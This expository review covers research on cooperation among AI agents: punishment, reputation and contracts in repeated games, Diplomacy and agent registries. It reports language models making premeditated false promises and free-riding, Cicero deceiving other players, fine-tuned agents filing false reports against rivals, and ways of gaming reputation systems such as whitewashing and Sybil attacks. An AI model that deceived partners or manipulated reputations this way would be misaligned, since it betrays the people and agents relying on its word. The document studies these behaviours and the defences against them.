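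One experiment paired the switching agent with a learner trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of 6 points. Two PPO learners ended up with a total of 2 points, but a PPO learner and the switching agent together earned 5.99. This worked even when the switching agent was still learning both of its policies. An agent that always used the cooperative policy earned only 0.7 points, while its PPO partner earned 3.7.

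Punishment was less useful in a game where players need to clean a river so that apples will grow. Two PPO learners earned 14 in total, compared with 16 for a PPO learner and the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner and the agent that always cooperated. The results varied a lot between runs, so the order is uncertain. But freezing a partner as punishment also stops it from cleaning, which hurts both players.

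*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and has agents exchange information about their rewards. If one agent always defects against a cooperator, the protocol effectively swaps the two agents' rewards during training. The defector then learns from its victim's low score, which makes cooperation the better choice. The method still works when all payoffs are rescaled, while an earlier method that learned its own incentives failed. However, every agent has to follow the protocol and report its rewards truthfully, so the method assumes some of the honesty that a selfish agent might lack.

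In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) needed neither shared rewards nor a rule for retaliation. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against other learners and half against simple programs. Each program's probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round were chosen at random and then fixed. The agents did not know which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves and adapt during the game.

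Weis and colleagues then studied the steps separately. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to find the best response to each one. This made it vulnerable to extortion, where a partner rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share. A new agent trained against it learned to extort it. When two extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

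In the full experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning also led to cooperation. Agents defected if they trained only against other learners or were told at the start what kind of partner they had. The random programs probably matter because many of them respond to how the agent treats them, while an untrained partner in self-play does not. The designers did not build in retaliation, but they did set up training so that an agent's treatment of its partner had consequences from the beginning.

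### More than two agents

When there are only two agents, each knows whom to punish. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups, which adds up the other agents' advantages and multiplies the sum by a single *S*. If one partner's greed makes *S* negative, the formula favours hurting every partner, including those that behaved well. The term does not identify who caused the loss, though agents might still learn to target the culprit if their actions affect partners differently.

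Larger groups also make it harder for agents to learn the benefits of good behaviour, since the reward may come much later and from a different agent. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, studied a game in which agents decide how much to give one another and then rate how others behaved. Agents trained with several standard methods learned to give everyone the same amount, whatever the recipient's reputation. Lin and colleagues instead built an agent that modelled how the others responded to ratings and traced the effect of its actions through those responses. This agent earned 99% of what it would have earned under full cooperation. The other agents already followed fixed rules for judging and rewarding behaviour, so the learner had to discover how to earn a good reputation under rules that were already enforced.

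## Do language models keep their promises when partners remember?

Piche and colleagues had to train language models to respond greedily to greedy partners. Models without that training might still keep their word if they expect partners to remember a breach. In Shi and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a model makes one decision and never meets the other players again. In their *When Agents Lie*, the same five agents play ten rounds together and learn after each round who broke their word.

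### When nobody will remember

In the one-shot study, the experimenters told a model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They tested the possible combinations of announcements in six games with three to five players, asking each question five times and using the most common answer. On average, the nine models broke their assigned promises in 56.6% of cases. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%.

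Many of these breaches hurt nobody. Shi and colleagues sort them by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming the other players do as they announced. The last column below shows how often the models committed each kind when the game made it possible.

| Kind of breach | Agent | Group | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | Cutting effort that a joint project was going to waste | 72.9% |
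| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | Promising money to a shared pool, then keeping it | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | Catching fewer fish than announced, to save the lake | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | Catching so many fish that the lake collapses | 19.3% |

The models took win-win opportunities almost twice as often as selfish ones, but this is weak evidence that they cared about the group, because the opportunities came from different games. The Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill, has no win-win breach, and the Volunteer's Dilemma has no selfish one. The labels also depend on how a gamble turns out, since an agent that promises to volunteer and then leaves the job to others counts as a saboteur if nobody else had promised to do it.

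The promise seems to have made no difference to some models. In half of the Diner's Dilemma cases, the experimenters had the model announce the cheap dish. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke their word in exactly half of the cases, always selfishly, as they would if they always ordered the expensive dish. Their results in the Public Goods game are similar. Each player can put between 0 and 5 tokens into a shared pool, so five of the six possible promises commit it to giving something. Both models broke their promises in 83% of cases, or five in six, as they would if they always gave nothing.

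A model that rarely breaks promises is not necessarily honest. Qwen3-30B never broke a promise in Public Goods, but in Weakest Link, where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward, it passed up more than nine in ten chances to gain from a breach that would have harmed nobody. It may simply have failed to look for a better move.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement, and the share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. The models had been asked only for brief reasoning, so they may have noticed the conflict without writing it down. They were also told to maximise their own payoff, and nobody could penalise them for breaking a promise.

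### Ten rounds with the same partners

In the repeated study, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick played the same six games in groups of five and chose their own announcements. Shi and colleagues ran 20 groups in each of 126 conditions, for a total of about 126,000 turns by individual agents. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after hearing the earlier ones, and then acted.

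Afterwards, the agents saw everyone's announcement, action and payoff. Each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, with a sentence or two of explanation, and saw its own scores and explanations again when it planned its next round. The other agents did not see its scores. If it distrusted a partner, it could respond only through its announcements and actions.

That could be enough to deter cheating. In the Diner's Dilemma, each agent earns 3 points a round if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. An agent that orders the expensive dish alone earns 6.80. If the others then order it for the rest of the game, an agent that breaks its promise in the first round gains 3.80 points and loses 9 over the next nine rounds. A breach in any of the last four rounds would still gain more than it lost, so cooperation could break down if the agents knew when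 the game would end.

Shi and colleagues told the agents which round had just ended but not how many there would be. In groups of a single model, the breach rate rose by no more than 4 percentage points in the tenth and final round of any game. The instructions for the first round did not mention that there would be another, so that round resembles a one-shot game and is a useful baseline for the rest.

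The following table averages each model's rate of broken announcements over the six games, when it played with copies of itself.

| Model | First round | Second round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | 65% | 62% |

On average, all three models broke fewer announcements as the game went on, and most of the improvement came after a single round. But the models became almost perfectly honest in some games and did not change or got worse in others.

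### Honest about being selfish

Claude Opus 4.6 changed most abruptly in the Diner's Dilemma. In the first round, every agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the second round, only 6% broke their announcements, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. The agents still earned almost exactly 2 points in every round, which means they kept ordering the expensive dish. The rate fell because most of them stopped announcing the cheap one.

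GPT-5.2 agents also ordered the expensive dish throughout, but they kept announcing the cheap one and broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round. When one or two GPT-5.2 agents joined a group with a Claude majority, their deception rate fell to between 19% and 27%. Their payoff was still about 2 points, so only their announcements changed.

In Public Goods, all three models at first broke most of their announcements, then diverged. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally, so each token contributed raises the group's total payoff by half a point. From the payoffs, one can therefore calculate the average contribution.

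| Model | Announcements broken, first round | Announcements broken, tenth round | Tokens given, first round | Tokens given, tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Claude agents became more honest and more generous, but still gave less than half of their tokens. GPT-5.2 agents began to announce truthfully that they would give nothing. Llama-4-Maverick agents kept failing to do what they announced, and their contributions shrank.

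An agent can improve by no longer making false promises or by keeping its promises to contribute. Once partners have seen a few promises broken, a false promise no longer changes what they do, so the agent loses nothing by stopping. Keeping a promise to contribute means giving up tokens in every round, so an agent has a reason to do it only if it expects the others to contribute less when it cheats.

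### When promises get worse

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, at least one player has to take on an unpleasant job. Volunteers earn 0, the others earn 1 if anyone volunteers, and everyone loses 5 if nobody does. In the first round, 98% of Llama-4-Maverick agents and 60% of Claude agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did, so everyone in these two models' 40 groups lost 5.

GPT-5.2 agents did much better at first but deteriorated. They broke 10% of their announcements in the first round and 33% in the tenth. Judging by the payoffs, at most three of the 20 groups had no volunteer in the first round, and seven or eight had none in the last. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to take advantage of others' willingness to volunteer. If so, five copies of the same model were all trying to take advantage of one another, and memory made matters worse by giving each a reason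 to expect that another would volunteer.

A broken announcement can also be harmless, as when Llama-4-Maverick agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. In the El Farol Bar game, players who go to the bar earn 10 points if fewer than half of the players go and lose 5 if more do, while those who stay at home earn nothing. Agents using the same model broke their word almost every time by announcing that they would go and then staying at home, which exploited no one. The announcements might have been bluffs to keep others away, but if so, the agents almost never took advantage of the empty bar, with only one visit by one agent in 1,000 turns.

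### Planned and unplanned breaches

Intending to break a promise before making it is a different problem from changing one's mind afterwards, and the agents' private plans offer some evidence of which happened. Shi and colleagues call a breach premeditated if the agent's plan already differed from its announcement and the agent then acted on the plan.

By this measure, every model premeditated nearly all of its breaches in the Diner's Dilemma. More than 90% of breaches in Public Goods were also premeditated. For GPT-5.2, the share fell to about a third in El Farol Bar and 4.5% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In those two games, an agent's best move depends on how many others make the same one. An agent that speaks early has to announce its move before hearing everyone else's, so it often has reason to reconsider.

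An agent that plans to deceive its partners can consider the risk of losing their trust, so that risk may deter it. If an agent instead changes its mind after new information arrives, a better remedy may be to let the agent revise its announcement before anyone acts.

The experiment may exaggerate how much deception the models plan, though. During planning, the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say in public, which suggests that the two could differ. The agent also saw its plan again just before it acted, which may have encouraged it to follow the plan. Asking only for an intended action would show whether the models make false announcements unprompted.

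### Models that read announcements differently

Partners can respond differently to the same history. In the mixed groups, a lone Llama-4-Maverick agent playing the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 to their 2.37. In both groups, the Llama agent announced first. It did even worse when it announced last, even though it had heard what the others said they would order. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

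Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpret announcements. In their account, Llama-4-Maverick treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when others announce it, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat announcements as cheap talk.

The study's figures do not fit this explanation very well. The payoffs imply that the Claude and GPT-5.2 agents almost always ordered the expensive dish. The Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds with Claude and 31% with GPT-5.2. The Claude agents deceived the Llama agent 14% of the time, and the GPT-5.2 agents did so 79% of the time. If false promises had led it to cooperate, it should have cooperated more with GPT-5.2. It seems to have kept ordering the cheap dish alongside Claude agents that mostly announced, truthfully, that they would not.

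The reverse arrangement shows that a record of past behaviour can achieve little. When one Claude agent joined four Llama-4-Maverick agents and announced last, it averaged 5.54 points and they averaged 1.98. If all four had switched to the expensive dish, all five agents would have earned 2 points, so the four could have reduced the Claude agent's payoff without lowering their own. They had seen every order it placed, but they mostly continued to order the cheap dish.

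Partners' trust in the Claude agent even rose, from an average of 2.90 in the first five rounds to 4.19 in the last five. This makes sense because Shi and colleagues defined a 5 as a player who reliably follows through, and the Claude agent deceived its partners only 15% of the time. It was a trustworthy free rider, and partners have no reason to act against such a player if their memory records only broken promises.

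In the Diner's Dilemma, a wide payoff gap means that one agent is gaining at the others' expense, because a free rider adds to everyone else's bill. This is not true of every game. The widest gaps occurred in El Farol Bar, where a lone Claude agent averaged at least 7.40 points while the four Llama-4-Maverick agents earned almost nothing. The Llama agents were staying at home anyway, so the Claude agent took nothing from them by going to the bar. In Public Goods and Weakest Link, no gap reached half a point.

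### Was it the partners' memory?

Honesty improved after agents saw the results of the first round, but several things changed at once. The agents learned that their partners could remember them, and they saw how the game worked in practice. They also had to rate one another on whether they followed through, which may have suggested that they should do so themselves.

Shi and colleagues did not test agents over ten rounds without the trust scores, or with new partners each round. If agents became just as honest when their partners changed every round, the risk of losing a particular partner's trust could not be the cause. Claude's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma suggests that this risk had a limited effect, because its agents adjusted their announcements almost at once and never tried to earn the higher payoff from cooperation.

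The experiment also gave partners a poor way to punish anyone. An agent that orders the expensive dish in response to a breach raises the bill for all four others, including those that kept their word. By contrast, the Diplomacy agents that Kramár and colleagues programmed to retaliate could attack the specific player that had cheated them. Shi and colleagues propose testing penalties for broken announcements next. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 now have successors, which may use memory differently.

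### Promises in Diplomacy

Language models that play Diplomacy can remember what other players did and punish them individually. In the games that Duffy and colleagues ran, each model received the orders from earlier turns, kept a private diary, rated every other player on a scale from enemy to ally, and could attack whichever player it chose. The researchers tracked the promises of four models, which still broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of them on average.

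These are rough estimates, since each model played only eight games, all as France, and GPT-4o's judgments were uncertain. If a message contained several promises, the researchers used only the one GPT-4o was most confident about, and they checked it only against the next set of orders. A promise of lasting peace that a player broke three turns later would therefore have counted as kept.

Kimi K2 broke its promises at the highest rate and Gemini 2.5 Flash at the lowest, but the kinds of promises they made explain little of the difference. Nearly half of Kimi K2's were promises to join an attack, which every model broke most of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash more often promised to stay neutral. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, its rate would have fallen only from about 51% to 48%. Kimi K2 also broke far more of its promises not to attack (49.3%, compared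 with 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash).

It is unclear how much the other players' memory kept anyone from breaking promises. Attitudes towards a player usually worsened as its army grew, so a strong player could lose friends without breaking any promises. To isolate the effect of a broken promise, researchers would need to compare how players treat France after it keeps a promise and after it breaks one, with its army the same size in both cases. The main opponents in the study were also small models, which may have made poor use of what they remembered.

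One comparison suggests that good relationships can hold a player back. OpenAI's o3 kept unusually good relations with other players even as it grew powerful. When players could not communicate, it beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' measure of success. With negotiation, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly ties made o3 less willing to take territory from its allies. They did not track o3's promises, so the result may reflect a tendency to avoid attacking friends more than a tendency to keep its word.

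### The dispute over Cicero

The question of what counts as an honest Diplomacy player arose earlier with Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta's researchers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Its language model based each message on the moves Cicero was planning at the time, which was meant to keep its messages consistent with its plans.

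*AI Deception* replies that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and kept afterwards. Basing messages on current plans helps only with sincerity, because Cicero could still switch to a better move later without warning the partner it had reassured. The paper also describes a case of deception that looked deliberate. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded it there.

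Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero in two dozen games with people, who played for more than 200 hours in total. They counted a commitment as broken whenever a player agreed to a move and did not order it. They included innocent changes of mind because the partner may still have relied on the promise. People in these games also marked which messages were lies.

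Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. The researchers detected commitments with a program that translated messages into formal descriptions of the moves they referred to. The program scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators, so it will have missed or misread some promises.

Cicero may also have had little to gain from deception. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three of the seven players communicate and varied what they could send. Players that sent meaningful messages about their moves finished with only about 0.2 more supply centres than players that sent random messages from old games, and the true difference could well be zero. By comparison, players finished with 2.8 more centres as France than as Russia. If messages hardly affect the result, a player gains almost nothing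 by lying, so it can be fairly honest even when no one will remember its lies.

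## Does reputation keep agents honest when partners change?

A language model that breaks an agreement during ten rounds with the same partners at least has to negotiate again with the agents it cheated. In an open market it may never meet them again, so any punishment has to come from other agents.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when such indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation. In its donation game, one agent decides whether to give up *c* points so that another gains a larger number, *b*. The two then swap roles and move to new partners, and no pair meets twice. If only the two agents involved see what happened, an agent never gains by giving, however long the game lasts. If everyone sees it, agents can help only those that have never refused to help. A donor then gives up *c* now and receives *b* a round later, so giving is a best response when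 *c* ≤ δ*b*, or δ ≥ *c*/*b*, where δ is the weight an agent gives to points received a round later.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2, so the threshold is 0.5. Two permanent partners playing grim trigger face the same threshold, so in theory strangers can sustain cooperation as easily as they can. But this requires accurate records, partners willing to act on them, and agents that keep the same identity.

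### Why punishers can look like cheats

The simplest record of an agent's reputation is a count of its good and bad deeds. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed one called an image score, which rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses.

Suppose Red has cheated Green, and then Blue, which has always cooperated, meets Red. If Blue refuses to help Red, Blue's reputation score falls. Yellow sees only the scores, so it may refuse to help Blue, which lowers Yellow's score too. A single breach can therefore spread distrust among agents that did nothing except punish. Blue can protect its score by helping Red, but then Red's cheating goes unpunished.

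Observers need to know whom each agent refused to tell Blue from Red. In work published from 2004 onwards, Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight rules that use this information and can maintain cooperation, known as the leading eight. The table compares an image score with a rule of this type.

| What Blue did | Image score | Rule that considers the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Helped an agent in good standing | Rises | Good |
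| Refused an agent in good standing | Falls | Bad |
| Helped a known cheat | Rises | Bad |
| Refused a known cheat | Falls | Good |

Under the second rule, Blue keeps its good reputation only by refusing to help Red. This gives agents a reason to punish on behalf of others, which second-order free riders lack.

However, the rule works well only if observers agree about Red. If Yellow never heard of Red's breach, it sees Blue refuse an apparently honest agent and lowers its rating of Blue. Agents that heard of the breach will then disagree with Yellow about Blue. Lin and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues, which found conditions where the leading eight become unstable once observers disagree.

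### Building a good record and spending it

A score for promise-keeping can also take account of how much evidence there is. The beta reputation formula, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002, does this as follows:

score = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2)

An agent that has kept eight promises and broken two scores 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 after keeping one promise, whereas a simple percentage would give it 100%.

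A long record of kept promises protects an agent that starts breaking them. An agent that has kept 100 promises scores 0.99, and it could break the next 100 before its score fell back to 0.5. Many systems therefore gradually give old evidence less weight, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.9 before adding each new promise. Neither count can then exceed 10, so the highest possible score is 11/12, or about 0.92, and seven breaches in a row bring even an agent with that score below 0.5. But this also helps cheats, because seven kept promises in a row bring an agent with the lowest possible score back above 0.5.

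An agent can exploit a reputation system by building up a good record, cheating until that record is used up, and starting again. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this oscillation and lists it among the standard attacks on such systems.

The formula also leaves out the value of each promise. A seller that keeps nine promises worth $1 each and breaks one worth $1,000 scores 0.83. Weighting promises by value would lower that score, but only after the seller had taken the $1,000. As with the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy, the first victim gets no warning from the record. A partner can limit its losses by not trusting an agent with much more than that agent has been trusted with before.

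### Do language models act on gossip?

Zhu and colleagues had eight language models play the donation game. Without gossip, six never gave anything, GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time. When each recipient could gossip by posting a public message about the donor in one of five tones, the models gave between 60% and 100% of the time. Each agent made only four decisions about giving, though, so this is better evidence that gossip starts cooperation than that it sustains it.

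The reasoning models responded to incentives much as theory predicts. They mostly did not give when the number of rounds was known in advance, even with gossip, but some of the chat models did.

Messages, which can explain why an agent refused to help, worked better than bare scores. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1 and nobody had explained what the numbers meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Even with an explanation, several models cooperated less than they had with messages.

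Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a more elaborate system called RepuNet. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents played in pairs. The researchers told some to look after themselves and others to seek shared benefits. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and of its own standing, each with a score from −1 to 1. It could also pass gossip to another agent, which rated the gossip's credibility. Agents also decided whom they were willing to meet again.

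They played a prisoner's dilemma, a game about joining a community energy-saving programme, and an investment game. Only the investment game involved an agreement that an agent could break. In that game, one agent proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the first agent could then divide it as agreed or keep more. The table shows the cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

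| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a large difference, but gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points. With just 20 agents, most of the benefit came from agents remembering their own partners and choosing whom to meet again, so these results are weak evidence about markets of strangers. RepuNet also repeatedly prompted agents to consider how others saw them, which may have encouraged cooperation by itself. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, which is a weakness in a warning system because a cheat's next partner needs to learn about the cheating.

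Agents that learn by trial and error also respond to reputation, at least when their designers reward them for having a good one. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained 15 agents on the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, regrouping them at random in every round. The agents always defected without reputation and cooperated about 95% of the time with it. But Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, to its reward. A good reputation could be worth 2 points more per round than a bad one, while defecting gained only 1, so the agents had reason to cooperate even if no partner reacted to their reputation.

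### Identifying a saboteur without stopping it

Agents with an accurate record still have to use it well. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, where five parties negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each. Every party had private preferences and a minimum it should accept. In each of up to 15 rounds, one party proposed a complete deal and the others voted.

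One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A deal needed the support of four of the five parties, so the saboteur could not block a deal alone. Every project had at least seven possible deals that met the minimums of all four honest parties.

The saboteur obstructs agreements but does not break them, because a deal takes effect as soon as it has enough votes. The same five parties meet throughout and keep their scores to themselves, so no record passes to anyone else. The experiment therefore tests only whether agents can judge one another and act on their judgments.

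After each negotiation, the agents read the transcript and scored one another in one of three ways:

- With the beta formula, the model counted good and bad signs and a program calculated the score, forgetting old evidence at the rate of 0.9. Accepting an offer that met its own stated conditions counted in a party's favour. Raising a new objection without explanation, once the others had dealt with the old one, counted against it.
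- With a rubric, the model combined five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party voted against a deal that failed by a single vote.
- With free-form scoring, the model chose its own criteria.

Only the scores carried over to the next negotiation.

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the setting with two stubborn but honest bargainers, the agents ranked the saboteur last in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. Free-form scoring worked best for Gemini, and the rubric worked best for Grok. The beta formula came second for both models and was the most consistent.

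Yet the scores alone did not reliably produce more agreements. The results below are for Grok in a setting with one stubborn bargainer, where agents without scores agreed 45.5% of the time. Agents given guidance were also told how to interpret the scores and use them when proposing and voting.

| Scoring method | Scores only | Scores with guidance | Guidance with the scores from the first column |
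|---|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 35.5% | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 68.5% | 61.5% |

The largest improvement over agents without scores was 23 percentage points. In the last column, guided agents received the scores that unguided agents had formed, and did about as well as agents that formed their own. The unguided agents therefore had enough information to reach many more deals. Guidance alone was also insufficient, since guided agents agreed only 49.0% of the time when the researchers fixed every score at 0.5.

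Many negotiations failed because an honest party held out for better terms and voted with the saboteur against an acceptable deal. The honest party usually identified the saboteur but rarely inferred that its own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to vote no. With guidance, agents more often designed deals to pass without the saboteur's vote. Gemini's free-form scores were the most accurate, but it benefited less from guidance than Grok because it often disregarded its scores when voting.

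Another weakness of the beta scores was that a stranger would have mistaken the saboteur for a newcomer. Its score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the agents reported much more good behaviour by honest parties than bad behaviour by the saboteur. Its long-standing partners could still tell that it was the worst of the five.

### When agents lie about one another

In the donation game, a recipient gains nothing by lying about a donor it will never meet again, but competitors often gain by lying about each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had language-model agents market products on social media, compete as chatbots, and fish in a shared lake. The agents could report others for breaking the rules, and at first any report removed its target from the game.

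In one set of tests, half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. The training did not involve reporting, but these agents filed many false reports in the two markets, where honest agents were removed nearly as fast as rule-breakers. At the lake, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the difference was strategic, because an agent in a market gains from removing any rival, while a fisher gains most from removing those that overfish.

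Checking each report with a small language model reduced the damage, but a liar could file another in the next round. Removing agents whose reports failed the check deterred lying but also punished honest mistakes. The researchers then gave every reporter a reputation similar to a beta score, and checked an accusation only when the accusers' combined scores were high enough.

A liar can protect such a score by mixing true reports with false ones. To prevent this, Ye and Steinhardt made false reports count more than true ones and added a penalty that grows with each false report. The table applies their formulas to two invented reporters. In the last two rows, false reports count three times as much as true ones.

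| Weight of a false report | 10 true, 10 false | 900 true, 100 false |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a true report | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Three times as much | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Three times as much, and growing | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The growing penalty was the most reliable method, coming first or second in 11 of 12 settings, but those games lasted only 15 rounds. In the long run, a diligent reporter that was wrong one time in ten would end up being ignored under the same rule, as the last column shows. Removing old mistakes from the record would help that reporter, but it would also let liars regain trust.

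Agents can also compare gossip with their own experience. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that gave nothing, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent with a bad record may be able to abandon it by taking a new name, which is called whitewashing. An agent that has kept two promises and broken eight has a beta score of 0.25, but under a new name it would have 0.5. Friedman and Resnick analysed the problem of cheap pseudonyms in 2001. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* explains that if new names are easy to get, others have to distrust newcomers and make them "pay their dues", which makes society worse off.

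The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how large this loss can be. Suppose δ = 0.8 and everyone defects against a newcomer in its first two rounds. An established agent that cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 point but then loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so it does better to stay honest. With only one round of distrust it would lose 0.8, which is too little to deter cheating. But honest newcomers go through the same two rounds, so they can expect 8.2 points instead of 10.

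An agent can also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. If the agent with a score of 0.25 invents 20 satisfied partners, its score rises to 0.72. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same principal.

Even if an agent's name is permanent, someone can replace the code behind it, and the new program then inherits the old one's record. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems do not address such replacements.

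### A public registry in practice

These problems already affect a system in use. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for registering AI agents and publishing feedback about them on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the standard's first months on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. By 13 May 2026, users had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

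The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but they can still do so by opening another account. Reviewers do not have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without such evidence. A rating on Base typically cost about a quarter of a cent, and a single top rating could raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100.

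Destroying a reputation was just as easy. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Because the registry placed almost no limit on the size of a rating, one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this particular attack.

To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers who shared a source of funds, which made up 59% to 91% of reviewers depending on the blockchain. This method could also flag unrelated customers of the same exchange, so the true share of fake reviewers may be lower. Without the flagged reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so someone can buy a good record. The standard leaves scoring and the detection of fake reviewers to other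 services, and Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems envisioned in the standard did not yet exist.

Payments are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments by AI agents to rate service providers. A provider earns a high rating from a particular buyer only if payments connect it to providers that the buyer already trusts. Creating a thousand accounts that pay one another does not help a cheat unless money also reaches them from that trusted network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of those buyers' total spending, which made it about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. However, a payment does not show that the provider kept its promise.

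## Do binding contracts work better than punishment?

Retaliation and reputation depend on other agents choosing to respond to a broken promise, but a binding contract is enforced whatever they choose. For example, a program can hold a buyer's money and release it only when the seller delivers, so neither side has to trust the other or decide later whether to punish it.

### Three ways to bind an agent

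*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "hard" commitments, which remove some of an agent's possible actions, from "soft" ones, which change its incentives. Kramár and colleagues used a hard commitment when they stopped Diplomacy agents from issuing orders that a contract ruled out.

An automatic payment is a soft commitment. The earlier contract, for example, made a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma pay its partner 2 points. If Red and Green set the payment at *t* points instead, the payoffs are as follows, with Red's listed first.

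| | Green cooperates | Green defects |
|---|---|---|
| Red cooperates | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| Red defects | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

Red earns more by cooperating, whatever Green does, if *t* is more than 1. Unlike grim trigger, the payment works even if the two agents never meet again. Making the payment large also costs honest agents nothing, as long as the enforcer never fines one by mistake.

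Agents can also hand their decisions to a mediator, a third party that announces in advance how it will act. Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, but defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If Green delegates, Red earns 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself. If Green plays for itself, the mediator defects for Red, which is what Red would have done anyway. Red therefore never loses by delegating, and nobody has to hold or transfer any money. However, Red gains nothing by delegating if Green defects on its own, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

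### Contracts without an exit, and contracts with a price for leaving

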